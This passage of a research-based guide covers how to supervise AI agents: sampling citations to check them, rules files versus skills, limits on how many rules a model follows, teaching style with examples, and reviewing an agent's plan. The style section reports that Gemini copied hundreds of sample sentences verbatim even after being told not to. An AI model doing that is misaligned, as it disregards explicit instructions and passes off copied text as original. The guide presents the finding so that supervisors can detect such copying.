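The method may have made the models look worse than they were. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in it, perhaps including sentences the source was never meant to support. The relevance check read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact check had the same limit, it would have marked down any claim taken from later in the page. The researchers did adjust the AI judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

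Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results of 78% to 94% from one benchmark and 65% for the best system in another. The tests used different questions and standards, so a supervisor can't use them to infer the rate for a particular briefing. An agent that provides more citations doesn't necessarily cite more accurately. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Google's research agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than any other system, but Perplexity's agent was more accurate in its citations.

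The invented brief asked for a document number, which makes claims slow to check because the reader may have to search 30 pages for one figure. The analyst now asks the agent to build a table as it reads, with one row per claim. Each row gives the country, the claim, the document, the page and the exact supporting sentence. A claim that combines two documents needs a sentence from each.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a workable rule that any concrete factual claim, number, comparison or attribution needs a source, but transitions and summaries of already sourced claims don't.

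If the table quotes exact sentences, a simple program can also search the document for every one and flag any that do not appear, which catches invented quotations. A person still has to judge whether a real sentence supports the claim. For example, "Permits take up to 30 days" does not support "permits take 30 days".

### Checking ten claims

Suppose the table has 120 rows when the agent finishes reading. The agent has to stop then to ask its two questions, so the analyst has it send the table with them. The analyst picks ten rows with a random-number generator and compares each claim with its passage and the surrounding sentences. If the agent chose the rows, or the analyst checked only the first ten, the check could miss a country where the agent did badly. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) applies a similar procedure to research agents, sampling sentences and discarding those that need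 no citation.

All ten sampled claims are correct. If a proportion p of all the claims were wrong, the chance of drawing ten correct ones would be about (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. So the analyst can say with one-sided 95% confidence that at most about 26% of the claims are wrong, which could still mean around 30 bad rows out of 120. An agent that got one claim in ten wrong would pass this check 35% of the time.

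A sample of ten claims with no errors does rule out the worst cases. If passages supported only 54% of the claims, as Onweller and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.6 on the web, such a sample would occur about twice in a thousand tries. At Claude Opus 4.5's 77%, it would occur about 7% of the time. The analyst would need 29 correct claims in a row to bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 10%, and 59 to bring it down to 5%.

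Checking the claims that could change the decision is usually a better use of time. In a random sample, a wrong population figure counts the same as a wrong permit time, but only the permit time could lead the board to choose the wrong country. The analyst therefore also checks every row on permit times and border delays, and keeps those results separate from the sample so that the 26% limit still holds. Neither check finds facts the agent left out, and a sentence in the draft can still be misleading even if the row behind it is sound. Keeping the row numbers in the draft lets the analyst check for misleading sentences later.

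## Standing instructions and written procedures

Much of what an agent needs to know, such as the currency a firm uses in its reports, stays the same from one task to the next. Standing instructions are rules or procedures that the supervisor writes once instead of repeating in every brief. They take two main forms, which enter the agent's context at different times.

An agent loads its rules file into context at the start of every session. Coding agents typically read one called AGENTS.md or, in Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public software projects that include one. The file takes up context in every model call, whether or not any of its rules apply to the task. Caching can lower the price of the repeated text, but the text still takes up the same amount of context.

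A skill is a procedure stored in a folder, with a file of instructions called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent first sees a short description of the skill and loads the full instructions only if it judges that they fit the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median SKILL.md is only about 1,200 tokens long. An unopened skill takes up little more of the agent's context than its description, but the agent may never open a skill it needs.

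Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, suggests choosing between mechanisms such as rules files and skills by asking who decides whether each one runs and what it guarantees. The harness always loads a rules file, whereas the agent usually decides whether to load a skill. Only a control outside the model can guarantee that the agent follows the text of either one.

### Do rules files help?

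Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The agents worked on 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite, an established collection drawn from popular Python projects that had no rules files, and 138 from CTXBench, a new collection drawn from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written rules files.

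Each agent tried every problem once without a file and once with a file that a model had written using the agent's own setup command. On CTXBench, each agent also tried every problem once with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests. The table shows the CTXBench results, with averages calculated from the published figures for each agent.

| CTXBench | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
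| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average success | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Average change in steps | | +3.9 | +3.3 |
| Average change in cost | | +23% | +19% |

Neither kind of file changed the success rate significantly. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.21), while model-written files lowered it by about 2 points on CTXBench (p = 0.37) and half a point on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87). However, the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones, by about 4 points (p = 0.038). The increases in steps and cost were also significant, including on SWE-bench Lite, where model-written files added 2.5 steps and raised the cost by 20%.

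The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per problem when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. When the researchers cut the section on testing from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost per CTXBench problem fell by 21%, with no significant change in success.

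Project overviews didn't help the agents reach the relevant code any sooner, although eight of the 12 developer-written files and nearly all the files written by three of the four models included one. GPT-5.1 mini took longer when it was given a file, because it searched for the file and reread it even though the text was already in its context.

The study cannot show everything a rules file might do. Tests don't check whether an agent followed a naming convention, for example. Python is also common in training data, so the models may already have learned much of what the files contained. A model had rewritten the CTXBench problem descriptions to make them precise, which left less for a file to add. But model-written files didn't help on SWE-bench Lite either, where the descriptions were the originals.

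A smaller study of two newer agents also found no clear benefit. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 problems and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python projects, with three attempts per condition. Claude solved 53% without a rules file and 56% with one, while Codex solved 59% without and 57% with. When the agents had pages they could read as needed, Claude solved 56% and Codex 53%. Khatri estimates that a study this size would miss a 30-point effect 43% of the time, so the result adds little to the larger study's evidence on success rates.

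In the traces, one project's file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt with the warning and 3.7 times without it, and runs with the warning took about a quarter less time. This covers only a few problems in one project, and Codex showed no such saving. Khatri also cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which rules files reduced run time and output. So rules files don't always raise costs, and the effect probably depends on which instructions they contain.

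### Procedures written by people and by models

Skills have done much better in tests. Li and colleagues assembled 87 tasks from fields including science, finance and office work, and paired each with skills that people had selected and checked. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness with and without these skills. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 12.6 in office work and 11.6 in software engineering.

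Skills that agents wrote for themselves made results worse. In three of the combinations, the agent wrote its own skills and then attempted the task with only those. Its success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while human-curated skills raised the rate by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points in an earlier edition of the benchmark, but the two results aren't directly comparable because both the agents and the tasks had changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that only 79 of the current 87 tasks matched those in an earlier set of 86, and some of the shared tasks had new instructions or skills.

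When Li and colleagues examined the traces, they found that some skills were confidently wrong, but also that the agent never opened some of the skills it had written, and that writing them had taken effort away from the task. The loss therefore doesn't show that models write bad procedures. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) avoided the last two problems by putting a skill directly into a single model call, and in that setup model-written skills often beat handcrafted ones. A newer benchmark, SkillLearnBench, tests methods for generating skills. For now, it seems reasonable to let a model draft a procedure if a person checks it and tries it on a real task before relying on it.

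Even good skills help less when the agent has to find them. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested this on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got these results:

| Skills available | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, with the agent choosing which to load | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
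| Search of about 34,000 skills, including the curated ones | 40.1% |
| The same search without the curated ones | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Two weaker models did slightly worse with the skills they found in the last search than with no skills. Having the agent first adapt the skills to the task recovered much of the loss, but only when the skills were reasonably relevant. A supervisor who knows which procedure applies can name it in the brief so the agent doesn't have to search.

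Liu, Ji and colleagues also argue that the original benchmark exaggerates the value of skills. In one task, the agent must identify days on which rivers flooded, and the three skills provided come close to a solution: they include the data service to use, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Li and colleagues rejected skills that leaked answers, but it is hard to distinguish an answer from useful expertise. Their 16.6-point average gain is therefore best read as the benefit of a procedure that fits the task closely.

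Comprehensive documentation brought a gain of only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less than tasks with one to three, though those tasks may have been harder. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the success rate, often because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked. Li and colleagues recommend stating when a procedure applies and giving a simpler alternative.

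### How many rules an agent can follow

Models follow rules less reliably as the rules accumulate, but the tests don't support a single limit on how many to give. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to write a text that followed 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, no model followed every rule in any answer, regardless of the rules' format or position in the prompt.

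As in FACTS Grounding, a single mistake fails the whole answer. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would therefore pass only 1.7% of the time. The task was also a single piece of writing, done without tools, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

Results look better when rules are counted individually. Kutomanov (2026) found in *Instruction Capacity* that GPT-4o mini, an older model, could follow about 37 word-replacement rules at once with 95% accuracy, but only about 18 when every word needed replacing. Kutomanov also reviews IFScale, a 2025 test in which the best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 instructions. Real instructions may be harder to follow than these artificial ones. In AgentIF, a test based on instructions from real agent applications, the best model fully complied with fewer than 30% of the instructions.

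*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026), however, cites two studies of real configuration files that found no drop in compliance as the files grew, within the small range of sizes tested. A supervisor with a dozen rules probably doesn't need to cut two of them to improve compliance with the rest. A supervisor with 80 should expect some violations in every long piece of work, and should not rely on another model to count them. Kutomanov reviews a test with ten instructions in which a model acting as judge rated 66% of answers fully compliant, while a program found that only 21% were.

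Where a rule appears can matter as much as the number of rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 models the same rules either in the user's message or in a document in their working environment. All 12 models broke the rules more often when the rules were in the document. The gap was 5 points or less for half the models and at least 45 points for the others. An important limit therefore belongs in the brief or the rules file rather than in a policy document among the sources.

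Repeating instructions has mixed results. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), moving a rule to the table row it governed raised compliance from 23% to 42%, but stating it in both places worked less well than stating it only in the row. The change affected only one of the two models tested. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, however, repeating every requirement at the end of the input raised compliance in long conversations by 22 points.

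### Why procedures can help when overviews don't

The results for rules files and skills are compatible if text helps mainly when it contains something the agent could not find or infer. An agent can learn how a project is organised by listing its folders, but it can't know that a test suite takes 20 minutes until it has run the whole suite. It may never guess which of several data sources has the official flood thresholds.

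Gloaguen and colleagues tested part of this explanation by deleting the projects' other documentation. The model-written files, which had mostly repeated that documentation, then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The SkillsBench results also fit the explanation, since the gains were largest in specialised fields that training data probably covers thinly. Khatri's near misses show that supplying facts isn't always enough. In one, the agent had the facts it needed but chose the wrong design. It had to renew a login token before the token expired, but it built a system that retried after a failure.

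The explanation is still partly a guess. The two lines of research used different tasks and agents, and only the documentation test varied how easily the agent could find the information itself.

### A test for keeping a rule

Liu, Yang and Zhao offer a way to weigh these considerations. In their model, the value of a rules file on an average task is

value = sum of (p × r × q) for all rules − cost of the file's tokens

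where p is the chance that a rule applies, r is what the agent gains by following it and q is the chance that the agent does follow it. If the agent would have done the same thing without the rule, r is zero. If the rule is harmful, r is negative.

But q may depend on the rest of the file. If each new rule makes the agent a little less likely to follow the others, a rule that is useful on its own can still lower the file's total value. Liu, Yang and Zhao prove that when there is a ceiling on how many rules an agent follows on average, adding every individually useful rule can do arbitrarily worse than choosing the best set. Without interference between rules, adding all the useful ones is best if they fit the budget. The studies of small files suggest that interference may be slight at first.

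A supervisor can only roughly estimate p, r and q for a house rule, by asking three questions. Would the agent get this wrong without the rule? Could it find the answer in its files? Does the rule apply often enough to load every time? In the invented example, the analyst's firm has a rules file for all its briefings, and the analyst asks these questions about five entries before the run.

| Invented rule | Could the agent work it out? | How often it applies | Decision |
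| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Be accurate and thorough." | Nothing specific to work out | Always | Delete |
| "The source folder contains laws, statistics and press articles." | Yes, by opening the folder | Always | Delete |
| "Convert amounts to euros at the average rate for the year they refer to." | No | Nearly always | Keep |
| A two-page method for comparing permit times between countries | No | One briefing in five | Make it a skill |
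| "Never upload client documents to an outside service." | Not reliably | Rarely | Keep, and block uploads |

The last rule stays because a single violation could do serious damage, even though p is small. For the permit method, the analyst writes a description that the agent can match to a task: "Use when comparing permit times in two or more countries. If only one country has data, report its figures without a comparison." This briefing compares permit times, so the analyst also names the skill in the brief.

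### Maintaining the rules

Rules files tend to grow because people add a rule after each mistake and seldom remove one. Liu, Yang and Zhao cite a study of 1,867 software projects in which the files more than doubled in length over their lifetimes, while deletions became rarer.

How often an agent follows a rule doesn't show whether the rule is worth keeping. If the agent left amounts in dollars in two of the firm's last five briefings, the currency rule is still useful, and the analyst should move or reword it rather than delete it. The agent may also follow a bad rule every time. Missing rules are even harder to assess, because nobody notices a rule is missing until something goes wrong.

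A single mistake may be a fluke, so adding a rule after every mistake fills the instruction file with exceptions. Liu, Yang and Zhao show that, under certain assumptions about costs, the best policy is to wait for a second occurrence before adding a rule. When a repeat would be expensive, it makes sense to add the rule at once.

Skills need maintenance too. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) notes that a skill can conflict with another or stop working after a model update, even if its text hasn't changed. It recommends running the same task with and without the skill and comparing the results. The analyst can test an old briefing the same way whenever the model changes. One pair of runs is too few to detect a small change in quality, but it will often show that the new model converts the currency without being told to, or no longer opens the permit method.

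## Teaching style and quality with examples

It is easy to write a rule for which currency an agent should use, but much harder to write one for how formal a paragraph should sound or how much it should explain. A finished sample shows both, as well as how long the paragraph should be and what should come first. It also shows things the supervisor never meant to teach, such as the sample's subject and recurring phrases, without marking which features matter.

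### What a model takes from an example

Models can pick up a pattern from examples in their context without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. The model chooses each word based on all the text before it, so if a few paragraphs open with a figure, the next one is more likely to do so too. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the context, and compaction can remove them during a long run.

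*LittleLearner* (2026) shows how strongly the length of examples carries over to a model's answers. The researchers gave a small model, trained on primary-school material, the same example maths questions with answers in different styles. After examples in full sentences, the model's answers averaged 374 characters, and it got 36.8% of primary-level questions right. After bare equations, the figures were 99 characters and 17.0%, and after examples that gave only the result, 41 characters and 9.2%. The paper reports exactly the same three lengths for the examples themselves, so it may have reused one set of figures. The accuracy figures still suggest that the short examples led the model to leave out working it needed. Likewise, a supervisor who gives an agent a terse example can lose reasoning as well as padding from its work.

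*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) notes that a description of the task sometimes works nearly as well as examples, and that combining the two often works better still. According to research reviewed in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), the choice and order of examples can move results from nearly random to about as good as those of a model trained for the task.

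### Copying the sample instead of the style

An agent learning from examples in context can also wrongly copy a sample's content or accidental features. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) provides the clearest recent case. The study tested six models available in January 2026, using 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their unusually consistent style. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and then wrote a review of a different kind of product in that person's style.

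A program measured the stylistic distance between each new review and the samples. Two reviews by the same person were typically 0.20 apart, and two by different people 0.37. The researchers counted an imitation as successful if the distance was below 0.26, the value that best separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

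Gemini had achieved this largely by copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, or more than seven per reviewer. When the researchers compared one half of each person's real reviews with the other half, they found only 58 identical sentences in total. Elsewhere Gemini changed only a detail. For example, it kept one reviewer's complaint about how hard it was to convince Fitbit to add something, but replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

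A longer prompt described the style and firmly told the models not to copy. Identical sentences fell from 13 to 1 for GPT 5.2 Pro and from 38 to 2 for Grok, but only from 743 to 690 for Gemini, and they rose slightly for Claude and DeepSeek. The distance between Grok's reviews and the target style also grew from 0.45 to 0.53, so some of the earlier similarity may have come from copying. Because the longer prompt changed several things at once, it is hard to isolate the effect of the ban on copying.

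Some repetition is acceptable. Apart from Gemini, most of the models reused phrases less than the human reviewers did. A firm may want every briefing to state a range or a missing figure in the same words, so the supervisor should tell the agent which phrases it may reuse.

### Likeness and quality

An automatic measure of likeness doesn't measure the quality of the writing. It may also measure more than style, as *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) found by testing how well models imitated 400 ordinary writers. Six models from 2024 and 2025 received a summary of what to write and five samples by the same writer. Four of them also wrote from the summary alone. A program trained on the writers' real work then picked the five most likely authors from a list of 50 to 150. The table shows how often those five included the right author for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

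| Kind of writing | No samples | Five samples | The authors' own texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Online forums | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

The program recognised most news articles even when the model had seen no samples, probably because each journalist covers particular subjects. The gain from adding samples is therefore more informative than the final score. Samples roughly doubled recognition for emails and blogs, but the model's informal writing remained far from the writers' own. No human readers judged the results.

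In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked human readers about likeness and quality separately. Three AI models and writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Both the models and the writers received 20 samples, a description of the style and an outline of the content. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the author's complete works.

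Readers compared an AI passage with a human one without knowing which was which. When judging likeness, they also saw the author's original passage. The 28 expert readers had written the human passages, but none judged their own. Another 516 readers had college degrees but weren't chosen for having trained in writing. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| | Experts, likeness | Experts, quality | General readers, likeness | General readers, quality |
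| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI prompted with 20 samples | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The first row is calculated from the published odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In a choice between two texts, the ratio is the square of the odds of picking the AI passage. The experts' ratio of 8.16 for the likeness of fine-tuned passages means they picked the AI's version nearly three times as often as the human one, or 74% of the time.

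Experts strongly preferred the human passages when the AI had only samples to work from, while general readers found the AI's passages equally faithful in style and somewhat better written. But the general readers barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.10 on style and 0.08 on quality, compared with 0.58 and 0.41 for the experts. So one colleague's approval is weak evidence that style guidance works, unless that colleague knows the kind of writing well.

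An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the experts tended to dislike the passages it flagged. Cliché density explained about 16% of the link between being flagged and being disliked. A rule against stock phrases is therefore worth having but would probably solve only part of the problem.

A single supervisor can rarely use fine-tuning, because it needs far more text than most firms have in one consistent style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning took 583 times as many tokens as prompting. The result with 20 samples is closer to what a supervisor can do, although the models date from 2024 and the task was literary prose, which depends more on a distinctive voice than a business briefing does.

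### Choosing the samples

More samples don't seem to help much. When Wang, Tripto and colleagues varied the number from two to ten, their scores hardly changed. Two to four good samples are a reasonable start, and a supervisor who has ten can choose the best few.

The samples should be alike in the features the agent should copy and different in everything else. If they all concern customs delays in one country, the agent cannot tell the house style from the subject. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found a related effect, where models trained on closely similar examples copied more blindly than models trained on contrasting ones.

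The direct evidence on using varied examples is mixed. Wang, Tripto and colleagues found that when the samples were on the same topic as the new text, the right author was recognized less often in every genre they tested, with a fall from 69% to 36% for emails. They suspect that a narrow range of subjects hid the writer's habits. But a separate measure, based on vocabulary and sentence features, fell only from 72% to 70%, so the effect on style itself may have been small.

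In Gupta and Ishihara's study, consistency looked more useful. Five of the six models came closer to a reviewer's texts when those texts were more alike, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.66. Part of this effect comes from the measure itself, because a new text can't be close to all the samples if they are far from one another. Consistent samples still make sense, since an agent given one formal and one chatty paragraph has no basis for choosing between them.

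Marking where the samples begin and end also helps. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024), Llama 2 often answered the example questions before the real one until the researchers put an explanatory sentence before and after the examples. The three other models didn't need this, and newer ones may not either. But the samples in a briefing contain facts about other clients, so a line such as "use these for style only, never for facts" is an easy safeguard.

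A sample may conflict with the brief's rules, as when a brief limits paragraphs to 120 words but includes a sample of 160. The supervisor can't assume that the agent will follow the written rule. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), an instruction gave a word a new meaning, and a single sentence that used the word differently could reverse the instruction's effect. That study tested one model of moderate size on single words, but for a long brief, too, the safest response is to edit the sample until it follows every rule.

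A supervisor who can't edit the sample should say in the brief which features to ignore, preferably after the sample. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested conflicting instructions within realistic text, and in 25 of 26 model configurations the model followed the later instruction more than half the time. It didn't test rules that conflict with samples, so the advice about order is only a guess from a similar case.

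### Turning edits into lasting guidance

When a supervisor rewrites an agent's paragraph, the edits show the agent what was wrong, but its next run starts without that correction unless someone saves it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early way to save such corrections, called PRELUDE. A model compares its draft with the user's edited version and writes down a preference that would explain the changes. It then retrieves and applies that preference when it works on a similar text.

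The experiment tested this on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 as both the agent and the user. The simulated user wanted a different style for each kind of source, such as bullet points for encyclopedia pages and children's stories for news articles. The table shows the total number of tokens the user had to change with each of several methods and with an agent that learned nothing.

| What the agent used | Editing of summaries | Editing of emails |
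| --- | --- | --- |
| One general preference inferred from early edits | +35% | −21% |
| Five similar past drafts with their edits | −20% | +4% |
| Preferences inferred from five similar past texts | −32% | −68% |
| The user's true preference, stated in advance | −86% | −94% |

Learning a general rule from a few edits made the summaries worse than learning nothing, because a preference that suited one kind of text spoiled the others. Retrieving preferences from similar texts worked much better, and the best version for emails reduced editing by 73%. Stating the preference in advance worked better still. That last advantage would be smaller in practice, because the simulated user wanted exactly what the written preference described, whereas people often discover what they want only when they see a draft.

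In a small human evaluation, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries. In 73% of the pairs, the majority preferred the summary based on inferred preferences to the one based on past edits.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) gives reason to doubt results from simulated users. With GPT-4o as the user, showing past edits and inferring preferences both improved the summaries after a single round. With 30 real people, who each revised up to ten summaries for either children or busy managers, showing past edits brought no significant improvement. Inferring preferences did, but that group had only eight people, who all seemed to have simply cut sentences. The researchers suspect fatigue and don't claim that inferring preferences is better.

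They also noticed an easily avoided failure. The model correctly recorded that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries were no shorter because the note didn't give the lengths of the original and edited versions. The notes also included little about what people had removed or why.

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool from April 2026 that lets a supervisor review an agent's work in a browser instead of a stream of text. The tool asks for the reason behind each edit or deletion and, if the supervisor gives one, saves both the change and the reason to a memory file for future runs. In the demonstration, a user asked Claude Code to rewrite a formal email in a lighter style with emoji, and the agent wrote the next reply that way without a reminder.

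This single walkthrough shows that the design can work, but it is not a user study, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge. The agent may also have had the earlier correction in its context when it wrote the second email. If so, the demonstration is little evidence that the memory file works. The emoji would also have been a mistake if the next email had been to a lawyer.

Edits often mix lasting preferences with corrections that apply only once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Keep*, trained small models to split feedback into separate rules and save only those that would apply again. Their method beat the best alternative by 1.1 to 1.6 points on average across five writing tasks with simulated feedback. Prompting the same models to sort the feedback, without training them, did not reliably beat saving no rules. Much larger models may sort better, but a supervisor can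 quickly say whether a correction is permanent.

An agent that maintains its own notes can also change them too readily. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a model turned specific failures into general rules and replaced older notes when newer feedback contradicted them. Replacing a note is sensible if the user has changed their mind, but it can erase a good rule if the latest request was an exception. The record format in *HabitusMem* (2026) helps because it stores each preference with its evidence, the situations it covers and its current status.

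### Four kinds of guidance compared

A supervisor can describe the desired style with adjectives, set rules that anyone can check, supply finished samples, or show a weak passage beside an improved one and explain each change. None of these studies compares all four, so any ranking has to combine evidence from different tasks.

Adjectives are quick to write but leave the most to guesswork. "Concise" could mean 50 words or 150. Gröner and Chiou's note about shortening was similarly vague, even though it described a real edit.

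Checkable rules such as "no more than 120 words" or "give the figure in the first sentence" suit anything a person can count or point to. But rules can be hard to follow together even when they don't contradict each other, such as a 120-word limit and a rule to explain the origin of every figure. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) calls this a soft conflict. Following every rule also doesn't guarantee that a paragraph will tell the reader anything useful.

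Finished samples show how features of style and quality work together, which is hard to put into rules, but an agent may copy the samples too closely. Pairing two versions with the same subject and facts makes it clearer that the agent isn't meant to learn either of those from the example. The stated reason then identifies which change between the versions matters.

In the experiments with past edits, the agent saw pairs without reasons, and the results were weak. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues got better results when a model put the lesson into words and applied it to similar texts. Pairs with reasons therefore look promising, though the evidence for them is still indirect. For most work, writing a few checkable rules and one or two such pairs seems a better use of the supervisor's time than writing a longer list of adjectives.

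### One edited paragraph and a blind test

Before the run, the invented analyst goes back to a paragraph the agent wrote last month for a food importer:

> Country A's licensing system is complex and changing. According to official sources, it issues import licences within 20 days, but people in the industry report that it may take longer. Companies should allow for this when planning to enter the market.

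The analyst had rewritten it like this:

> An import licence in Country A takes about seven weeks on average, so a firm that wants to sell by September should apply in early July. The law sets a limit of 20 days (document 3), but importers surveyed last year waited 50 days (document 9).

An agent might conclude from this edit that the analyst likes concise writing. In fact the new version is four words longer. It is better because it starts with the time the reader has to plan for and says what to do about it. The September date belonged to that client and shouldn't become part of any rule. The analyst saves the pair with this note:

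> Rule: Start with how long the reader should expect to wait and what that means for their dates. Then give the legal limit and the observed time, each with its document number. If there is no observed time, say so.
> Reason: The reader has to choose a date, and the old version left them to work it out.
> Applies to: Paragraphs about permits, licences and border delays.
> Status: On trial.

To test whether the note helps, the analyst picks ten other waiting times from old briefings, none of them about import licences. The agent writes a paragraph on each one twice, in separate runs with the same facts. One run uses the instruction "be clear and concise", and the other uses the rule and the pair. Testing on the import licence paragraph would prove little, because the agent could score well by copying the answer.

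A colleague who edits briefings receives the ten pairs without labels, in random order. For each pair, the colleague says which version would be more useful to someone setting a date, then reads a published paragraph that was in neither set of instructions and says which version sounds more like it. The analyst checks the facts separately, since the colleague can prefer a version on both questions even if it has a wrong figure.

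If the analyst used an AI judge instead, the judge would need testing too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) checked that its judges could tell a story from a ruined copy before relying on their preferences. The analyst could do the same by scrambling the sentences in a few paragraphs.

Suppose the colleague finds the version with the rule and the pair more useful in eight cases out of ten. If the two sets of instructions were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen about 5.5% of the time. That is encouraging enough to keep using the note on a trial basis, but it can't show whether the rule or the pair made the difference. The analyst would need a third set of paragraphs, written with the rule alone, to find out.

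The analyst also runs a program that checks for strings of six or more words shared with the sample. It finds "a firm that wants to sell by September" in two paragraphs about building permits, which don't involve sales. The analyst adds a second pair, about border inspections, that mentions no month and advises the reader to keep extra stock instead of applying early. The next test uses ten new waiting times because the first ten influenced the guidance.

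## Reviewing the plan before work starts

A brief describes the finished work but not how the agent will produce it. Many agents can first write a plan, a list of the steps they intend to take, and wait for the supervisor to accept or change it. Changing a step at this point takes a sentence, while changing it two hours into the work can mean redoing every section built on that step. Restoring a saved state may not help, because the agent would still be following the same plan.

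*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Before acting, the prototype shows the user its plan, which the user can accept, edit or replace by asking for a new one. The researchers expect joint planning to expose misunderstandings, bring in what the user knows, make up for weak planning by the agent and make the run easier to follow. In one of their examples, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to search Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can correct the plan. The agent would have had little reason to ask a clarifying question, because the request was clear.

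### What a sound plan leaves open

Plans are often short. On three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps. For a request to create a spreadsheet of the latest research papers on computer use, the plan was to search by keyword and then create the file. This outline is sensible but doesn't show how recent a paper must be or whether one that only mentions the topic counts.

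*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how often a good plan still leads to a bad result. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. A plan scored 5 out of 5 if it covered every requirement in full detail. The agent had such a plan in 717 attempts, and 235 of them, about a third, ended with a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures the agent chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, and in nearly all the others it failed to produce a usable action.

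One task was to plan a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but it required the agent to choose an itinerary, and the agent usually chose one that didn't match the request. The agent succeeded 6% of the time when it worked from the original plan without help, and 23% of the time when participants could check and correct each action. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Still, no one could have known from the plan which itinerary the agent would pick.

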